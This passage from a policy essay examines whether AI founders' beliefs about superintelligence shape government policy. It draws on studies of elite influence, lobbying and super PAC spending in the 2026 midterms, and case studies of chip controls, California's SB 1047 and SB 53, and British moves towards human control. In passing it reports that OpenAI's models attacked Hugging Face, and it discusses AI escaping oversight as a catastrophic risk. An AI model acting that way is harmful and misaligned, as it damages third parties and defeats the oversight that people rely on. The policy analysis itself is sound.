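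A survey could do better by measuring timing and outcome beliefs separately, because an early date may push hopeful and worried people in opposite directions. Suppose that expecting AGI within five years raises support for a slowdown by 20 points among people who fear the outcome and lowers it by 20 points among people who welcome it. If the two groups are the same size, a researcher who asks only about timing will find no effect. She could detect it by estimating

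S = a + bT + cO + d(T × O)

where S is support for a slowdown, T is 1 for people who expect AGI soon and 0 for everyone else, and O is 1 for people who expect a bad outcome and 0 for everyone else. In this example b is −20, the effect of an early date on hopeful people. The effect on worried people is b + d, so d is 40.

A researcher surveying founders would also have to ask about several policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) is a useful model because it measures support for slowing AI and support for banning advanced AI with three questions each. A survey of founders should distinguish state laws, approval before release and international limits, since Altman opposed approvals and supported international limits in the same month.

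A researcher could hold party and financial interest constant by comparing employees of one company who vote the same way and own similar amounts of its shares, but differ in whether they expect a transformation. Asking them about regulation of taxis and florists as well would show how much of their opposition to AI rules comes from a general dislike of regulation.

She should then question the same people again after events such as the Hugging Face attack or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A founder's upbringing and general attitude to regulation change little in a year, so they are unlikely to explain why his policy views changed when his forecast did. His finances can change much faster, as they did with Anthropic's stock market listing, so she would need to record them each time. People may also adopt forecasts that suit policies they already favour, and several rounds of questions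 would help her see which changed first. The Forecasting Research Institute could add these questions to its panel, if technology leaders would answer them.

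## Studies of whether wealthy people and companies get the policies they want

A complete survey of what founders want from government would not show whether they get it. Political scientists have long studied whether wealthy Americans get the policies they want, and the problems they ran into also apply to AI. Public records often show whether officials listen to a person or company (access) and what that person or company pays for lobbyists, campaigns and staff (spending). To measure whether policy turns out differently as a result (effect), a researcher also needs some idea of what the government would have done otherwise.

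### The oligarchy study

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, in 2014. They concluded that economic elites and business groups have a substantial influence on US policy and that average citizens have little or none. Journalists said this proved that America was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

Their data cover 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed change in policy. For each one, Gilens estimated how many people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income favoured the change, recorded where 43 interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Gilens and Page then estimated

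P = a + b₁M + b₂R + b₃I

where P is 1 if the policy changed and 0 if it did not, M and R are support among middle-income and affluent people, and I is the position of the interest groups. Taken alone, each of the three had a statistically significant link with policy, with coefficients of 0.64 for middle-income people, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. With all three in the equation, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, while the others stayed at 0.76 and 0.56. Middle-income people seemed to get what they wanted only when richer people or organised groups wanted it too.

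The two income groups mostly want the same policies, so it is hard to tell which group's preferences affect what the government does. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error.

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) generated artificial data in which middle-income people had a little over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20 per cent of trials, a regression like Gilens and Page's estimated that influence to be practically zero. Gilens and Page replied that his artificial data did not match theirs and that correlated variables do not violate the assumptions of regression. They are right on the second point, since correlation makes the estimates less precise but does not invalidate them.

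Bashir also makes a criticism that does not depend on the simulation. The model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it omits most of what decides policy. Swapping the two income groups' coefficients makes the affluent appear powerless, but the model still predicts almost as many policy changes correctly.

### Who wins when they disagree

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same data but compared the majority views of affluent and middle-income people. The two majorities were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals (89.6 per cent) and disagreed on the other 185.

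| | Government made the change | Government did not |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent majority in favour, middle-income majority against | 40 (affluent win) | 67 (middle wins) |
| Middle-income majority in favour, affluent majority against | 20 (middle wins) | 58 (affluent win) |

When affluent and middle-income people disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53 per cent) and middle-income people 87 times (47 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent wanted, compared with 26 per cent of those that only middle-income people wanted.

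Some of the wins don't fit the usual picture of what rich people want. For example, the affluent supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 while middle-income people opposed it, and the policy was adopted. A simple count of wins also gives every question equal weight and can count one decision several times. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each recorded as a separate victory for the affluent.

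People with low incomes did worse. When only they favoured a change, it happened 18.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent when no group favoured it. Branham and colleagues say this difference could be due to chance.

### How a sensible method can go wrong

In his earlier work, Gilens tried to avoid the problem of shared preferences by studying only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two datasets disappears or reverses in the combined data.

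In an invented example, proposals that richer people like more have a 35 per cent chance of adoption when 30 per cent of poorer people favour them, and a 45 per cent chance when 50 per cent do. Proposals that poorer people like more have a 25 per cent chance when 50 per cent of poorer people favour them, and a 35 per cent chance when 70 per cent do. In both groups of proposals, 20 more points of support from poorer people add 10 points to the chance of adoption. But if the groups are the same size, the average chance in the combined data is 35 per cent at every level of support, so poorer people seem to have no influence.

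The same method implies that American policy ignored Democrats and independents for two decades and, in one data set, that more support from women made a policy less likely. Enns finds both results hard to believe. But he does not conclude that everyone has equal influence. When he simulated a government that listened to only one income group, his corrected method still showed policy following both groups. The groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whose views influence policy.

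The example also assumes that, at any given level of support, proposals richer people prefer are more likely to pass, as they are in the real data. Politicians may favour those proposals for their own reasons, or business groups and billionaires may be pushing for them. In Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, a statistician asks Enns whether the political conclusion has changed much, since the very rich still seem likely to have far more influence than other people. Enns agrees that influence probably rises steeply at the top, but says nobody should cite these studies as evidence of it.

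### The affluent are not billionaires

A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that together. Some political networks of very rich donors ask members to give more than that every year. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they could not test this with their data.

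The very wealthy seem to want different policies from the public. Pacific Standard's *What the One Percent Wants From Our Politicians* reports that in a survey of the richest 1 per cent, 17 per cent thought the government should redistribute wealth to reduce inequality, compared with 53 per cent of the public. The views of people worth $40 million or more were even further from the public's. Page and Bartels, who worked on the survey, caution in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us* (2013) that it was a small pilot study in a single metropolitan area. By contrast, most of the technology founders whom Broockman and colleagues surveyed favoured taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

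Gilens's data also end in 2002 and cover only issues pollsters asked about. Few voters have a view on how a company should test a model before release, and companies may have more influence over technical rules that get little public attention.

### Lobbyists, experts and fellows

OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023. In 2025 it spent about $3 million, as did Anthropic. A company that expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to hire lobbyists, but so does any company that has grown this quickly and now cares about copyright, electricity and government contracts. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, up from around $20 million a year before ChatGPT existed. American companies have to disclose their total lobbying spending and the subjects they raise, but not how much they spend on each, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's total concerned AI.

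In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, which happens when policy serves an industry at the public's expense. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned capture of academic research. The interviews identify ways companies could gain influence, but they don't measure how often each one works. Agenda-setting can also come from sincere belief, since an executive who thinks superintelligence is two years away will tell senators so whether or not it helps the company.

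Donors can also pay the people who advise politicians. *Politico* reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards existential risk and away from present harms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation that made its own decisions.

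Technology companies fund similar posts. Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI helped to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run congressional fellowships since the 1970s. Both programmes provide access, but a senator who asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. A researcher could measure the fellows' effect by comparing offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

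### When a policy matches a request

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and received more than 10,000 responses. In its response, OpenAI asked the federal government to relieve AI developers of the burden of state laws. In the plan, published in July, the White House told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money on AI. Anyone comparing the submissions with the final text would count this as a success for OpenAI.

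The Trump administration was already hostile to AI regulation and might well have opposed state rules even if OpenAI had never written to it. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and he repealed it on his first day in office, weeks before the consultation began. The plan also did not deal with copyright, though OpenAI had asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted works.

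Comparing texts can also miss influence. The venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and helped produce the plan, so investors' views could have shaped it even if no investor had sent a submission. Researchers could test for influence better by finding unusual requests that officials had not already endorsed and checking whether they appeared in drafts written before the submissions arrived.

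In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens defends his work and draws the same distinction between a group's influence over policy and mere agreement between policy and what the group wants. His critics used this distinction against his finding about the affluent, but it applies equally to anyone who sees a law that Andreessen likes and assumes that his money got it passed.

### The 2026 midterms

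The midterm elections are the largest test so far of AI money in politics. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future, which Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz fund, and Public First, which Anthropic supports.

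Spending on one Democratic congressional primary in New York exceeded $20 million. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First backed him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a candidate who shared its view of regulation. Its opposition to Bores may still have frightened other politicians who were considering similar laws.

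| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
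| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

Most of the House and Senate figures come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the New York and South Carolina figures come from Stan. Their figures sometimes differ, and White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million.

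The networks mostly stayed out of close contests in November. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated a few days before the vote that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the companies had realised how unpopular AI was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

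These defeats are weak evidence that the money had no effect. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres. Many Republicans in close races would have lost that year regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost. A group that spends heavily on struggling candidates will also tend to look ineffective, even if its spending narrows their losses.

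Victories can overstate a donor's influence, because a donor who backs near-certain winners will have a high success rate even if the money changes nothing. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

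Ohio shows how easily a group can take credit for an election result. When Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said it was "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. Trump carried Ohio easily in 2024, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so the national mood could explain both results.

Advertisements funded by AI super PACs may win votes for a candidate without building support for an AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither message concerns AI. The donors presumably hope that the candidates they help elect will be grateful, but Congress has not yet held the votes that would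 show whether they are.

### Belief or business

Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which also built up a large fund to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish the others. An industry can dislike regulation without expecting a Singularity, so the AI donors' use of this method is poor evidence that they are motivated by a belief about superintelligence, particularly as Andreessen apparently holds no such belief.

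Public First's funding is harder to interpret, because the rules it asks for would bind both Anthropic and its competitors. Sledge notes that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. This suggests that Anthropic cares about how its political spending looks, but it would have reason to care whether it was acting out of worry about AI or ordinary business caution.

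Donors with no AI company of their own are more informative. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans, had $977,000 of primary support from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation. Its funder, Chris Larsen, made his fortune in cryptocurrency, so the usual business explanation fits him less well than it fits Brockman or Amodei. He may still own shares in AI companies, and people can want AI regulated because they worry about jobs or children rather than superintelligence. Researchers could learn more by asking donors like him when they expect AGI and checking whether those who expect it soonest give the largest share of their wealth.

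## Case studies: tracing policies back to beliefs

Researchers who study many decisions at once have trouble working out what a government would have done in different circumstances. They can instead examine closely how officials made one decision, using a method political scientists call process tracing. They break a causal explanation into steps and check each step against the record of the case. For example, if a president bans a product the day after meeting a campaigner, the campaigner may have persuaded him, or he may have settled on the ban a month earlier and held the meeting for publicity. Dated drafts of the order could show which happened.

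For a belief about AI to shape policy, someone must expect AI to transform the world, that expectation must reach an official, and the official must then do something they would not otherwise have done. Most accounts of Silicon Valley's influence on policy document the first two steps and assume the third.

### Two tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the two main tests in the 1990s. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but passing does little to confirm it. A murder suspect who was in another country on the day of the crime is innocent, but being in town does little to show guilt, because many other people were there too. In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very unlikely if the explanation were false. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but failing to find a gun does little to clear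 him, because most murderers get rid of it.

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should count. If S is the story, R the rival explanation and E the evidence, then

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given R) × P(R)]

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50 per cent chance that a belief in superintelligence influenced a minister's decision. If it did, she almost certainly heard the argument before deciding (95 per cent), but she may well have heard it even if it did not (60 per cent). Finding that she had heard it therefore raises the chance only to 61 per cent, while finding that she had not lowers it to 11 per cent. A private note in which she gives superintelligence as her reason is unlikely to turn up if the belief influenced her (20 per cent), and very unlikely if it did not (2 per cent). Starting again from 50 per cent, finding the note raises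 the chance to 91 per cent, while not finding it lowers the chance only to 45 per cent.

Nobody knows these percentages for real cases, but the arithmetic shows why a meeting between a minister and a chief executive is weak evidence of influence.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hinton signed it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded within two weeks. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that the alarm was loudest from the developers themselves and that "we must take those warnings seriously." They point out that he presented his proposals for global governance as a direct response to the statement and treated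 it as the common view of experts who in fact disagreed.

When an official cites a document as his reason, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it influenced what he said. The effect on what the UN did was smaller. Guterres had been planning a global agreement on digital technology since 2021, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT had made AI a concern of most governments, so he would probably have proposed something that year anyway. In June he welcomed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, but the advisory body he appointed that October did not recommend creating one in its 2024 report.

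The British case has more steps to check. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute originated in a 2023 meeting where Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". He has since taken a job advising Anthropic, which is a reason to rely more on the documents than on his memory.

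The meeting took place on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have started Sunak's interest. The government had already announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, mainly to help Britain build and adopt the technology, so the meeting did not start the spending either. In June Sunak put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce turned to testing models for dangerous abilities and later became the institute. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech in October.

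The best rival explanation is that Sunak wanted Britain to have a leading role in the world after Brexit. This explains why he held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, but not why he devoted it to the most advanced models and the danger of losing control of them. More than 100 unions, charities and academics complained beforehand that he had sidelined workers and present-day harms. A prime minister who only wanted prestige could have avoided that dispute by choosing a broader agenda. The change in the taskforce's purpose and the choice of Hogarth are therefore good evidence that the belief mattered.

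Its influence was limited, though. The 28 countries at Bletchley signed a non-binding declaration, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, so public excitement about chatbots can't have caused the policy. Three weeks before the restrictions, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

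People who took transformative AI seriously were close to the October 2022 decision to restrict chip exports to China. Eric Schmidt had chaired a national commission that recommended in 2021 keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, founded a Washington think tank with money from Open Philanthropy. It published detailed proposals for chip controls, and Matheny and several colleagues later worked in the Biden White House. The argument had reached the relevant offices well before the decision, which is necessary for it to have had an influence but doesn't prove that it did.

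Direct evidence that belief in the singularity shaped the chip rules is harder to find. The rules covered very fast chips that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, which developers need when they link thousands of chips to train a large model. But the same links are useful in supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, and officials gave China's military modernisation as their main reason. The government had also cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020, under a president who showed little interest in AGI. Sullivan listed biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing, so his reasoning did not depend on AI being unique.

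A rule from January 2025 is better evidence. The outgoing Biden administration limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. Fear of smuggling to China explains part of this, but few governments would annoy so many friendly countries over an ordinary technology. Two months later, Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said he expected extraordinarily capable systems quite soon, probably during Trump's term.

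Trump's administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and in December he said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He wanted to beat China at least as much as Biden had. David Sacks and Jensen Huang argued that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas Amodei argued that it would give China the means to build superhuman AI.

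The goal of competing with China can justify either selling it chips or withholding them, so it doesn't fully explain a person's position. The choice also depends partly on when they expect AI to transform the world. If that happens by 2027, a two-year lead in computing power could decide the competition, and market share in 2035 hardly matters. But market share matters a great deal if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did. Amodei explicitly made the argument for the importance of a short-term lead in a January 2025 essay, which estimated that the AI he forecast for 2026 or 2027 would require millions of chips. Financial interests predict the same positions, since Huang sells chips and Amodei's competitors in China need them.

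### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of a bill written in expectation of much more powerful AI. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had then reached. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A senator worried about deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs would have had no reason to write a bill that covered no existing product. Its content is therefore strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the expectation of much more powerful AI influenced its drafting.

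The bill divided people who expected superintelligence. Hinton and Musk supported it, and so did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would drive talent out of the state and that Congress should regulate such models. Andreessen's firm, Meta and Google also opposed it. On 23 September 2024, while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill, Altman published his essay saying that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away.

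Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill six days later, so the believers who supported it lost. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Earlier that month, he had told a business audience that he feared a "chilling effect" on the industry. These statements fit the explanation based on growth and jobs. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that month, most of them dealing with harms that voters could already see, such as deepfakes, so he was not against regulating AI in general.

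Public opinion does not explain the veto well, because the governor could have cited polls to support either decision. The bill's supporters published polls showing large majorities for it, while the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, published one with the opposite result.

Wiener tried again, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) |
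|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
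| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the cost of training the model, for violations that cause serious harm | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 still shows the influence of belief in the Singularity. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But legislators had dropped the expensive requirements. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks by then, so the law mostly required them to continue. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it.

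Comparing the two bills suggests that the belief can put a subject on the agenda and shape the wording of a law, but that it could not make Newsom accept a cost that the industry opposed. He probably changed his mind because the second bill imposed a lower cost and because a report from experts he had appointed recommended requiring companies to be more open. No serious accident had happened between the two bills that could explain the change.

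### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, a form of federal preemption. Altman had told senators that month that companies could hardly comply with 50 different sets of rules. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that ten years was far too long, because AI might change the world fundamentally within two. He wanted a federal transparency standard, which could later replace state laws. He and Altman had similar forecasts but took opposite sides, as Brockman and Amodei did when they funded rival campaigns in 2026.

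On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei got the result he wanted, but there is little sign that he caused it. The decisive senator, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general had objected that Congress was taking away the states' powers. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill without noticing the provision, came closest to Amodei's reasoning. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, though a person can think that without expecting superintelligence.

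Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again seeking support for similar preemption language. They failed to get it into that year's defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In 2026 lawmakers began offering federal rules in exchange for blocking state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft published on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but also required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and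 consumer groups objected. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a tougher exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would override state laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

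OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot explain the audits in the June draft, but it may explain why, by September, senators wanted the power to block models. Amodei's essay and the public warnings from Anthropic researchers also appeared in September, so we cannot tell from the dates alone whether the incident or the forecasts influenced the senators more.

After the midterms, AI became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked both candidates for a plan that would "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement". He mentioned young people's jobs, energy bills and farmers' water before experts' warnings of a catastrophe. Those everyday worries wouldn't lead someone to ban AI that improves itself, so the request almost certainly comes from the idea of an intelligence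 explosion.

It is less clear how the idea reached Hickenlooper. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 programme on the subject with the Future of Life Institute, so the idea could have reached Washington through funded work. But he could equally have read Amodei's essay in a newspaper.

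Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, legal liability for developers and stronger export controls. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions and hacking. He also wanted the public, "not a small handful of tech leaders", to decide how companies develop AI. A warning from technology leaders can evidently increase support for reducing their power.

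Some of the evidence that process tracing needs may not exist. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise Schumer for doing much of the Senate's work on AI in private meetings in 2023. They object because the public could not follow the discussion. Researchers could not follow it either, so they cannot check whether an executive's forecast changed a senator's mind.

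### Public opinion as a rival cause

Politicians may limit AI simply because voters want them to. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of these, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Only 16 per cent wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate it until Congress did, and another 20 per cent would let them do so indefinitely.

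The off-switch figure is the least informative of these. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement that mentioned no cost or mechanism, and it is hard to see why anyone would object to an off switch on those terms. Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey: 57 per cent wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative was one with safety rules.

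The questions in which people had to choose between two policies are better evidence. Voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent, and preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and the institute favours stronger rules, but the margins are large enough that a better sample would probably show the same preferences.

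Public opinion explains the fight over state laws quite well. Even among Republicans, only 20 per cent wanted to bar states from acting, and Congress has repeatedly failed to do so. Trump could still sign his order because an executive order does not need a majority in Congress. But public support for mandatory standards had not produced a federal law by late November. Voters had not previously ranked AI near the top of their concerns, so politicians could ignore their views on it. That may be changing. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

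Public opinion cannot explain the 2022 chip export controls, because officials designed them before most voters had thought about the subject. In the June survey, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported controls on exports to adversaries, but they may have been approving of a policy they already knew about.

Voters' fears also partly depend on the technology elite's beliefs. Somebody who wants an off switch may have got the idea from a film, a news report about Hugging Face or Amodei. If it came from Amodei, public opinion is one way his belief affects policy, rather than a competing influence.

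### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

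The official announcement attributes Burnham's view of the tipping point to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November. He also quoted to the committee a letter from the institute's directors, dated 29 November. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

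*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the prime minister's G20 plan on 22 September, so his weekend conversations with two executives in November could not have prompted it. In September, Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker, which suggests diplomatic ambition. The November conversations may still have changed what he wanted the agreement to cover.

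Ministers under Burnham's predecessor had talked about AI very differently. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, Kendall (2026) said in January that Britain was "in a race for the future". In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026) still promised in June to win for Britain on AI, but also mentioned dealing with the risks. Burnham took office in July, and UnHerd (2026) relayed a report that his team wanted a strategy less centred on the United States. A new leader who wants to distance himself from Washington has a political reason to talk about control while Trump talks about racing China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

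Incidents are another strong rival to belief as an explanation for AI policy. Brandt and Segal found that more than 70 per cent of the foreign policy experts in their study considered a serious AI accident the likeliest trigger for change in how governments handle AI. In September Chi Onwurah, the chair of a Commons committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), gives the Hugging Face attack as the reason for asking. Later that month the minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

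In the week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced Britain's welfare department to take services offline. He said that AI tools had helped the attackers, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The measures he announced seem to have different causes. The attack is enough to explain why he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised to pass a cyber security bill, but it does not explain the principle about AI that builds its own successors. The attackers were people using AI as a tool, and a prime minister worried only about hackers would have had no need to mention recursive self-improvement. The principle came from people who expect recursive self-improvement, and the institute's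 letter is the most direct source.

The institute's own reasons therefore matter. It tests models itself, so its directors could have become worried by watching them improve. They also relied on company figures. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares. AI companies benefit when such figures sound impressive, although that autumn they also had an interest in not alarming governments.

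Security officials had voiced similar fears before Burnham took office. In a Lords debate in January, a Conservative peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). MI5 has no commercial interest in promoting AI, but it may have taken the idea from the AI Security Institute, whose origins go back to Sunak's meeting with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. If so, the leaders' greatest influence on Burnham may have come through an institution they helped to inspire three years before he called them.

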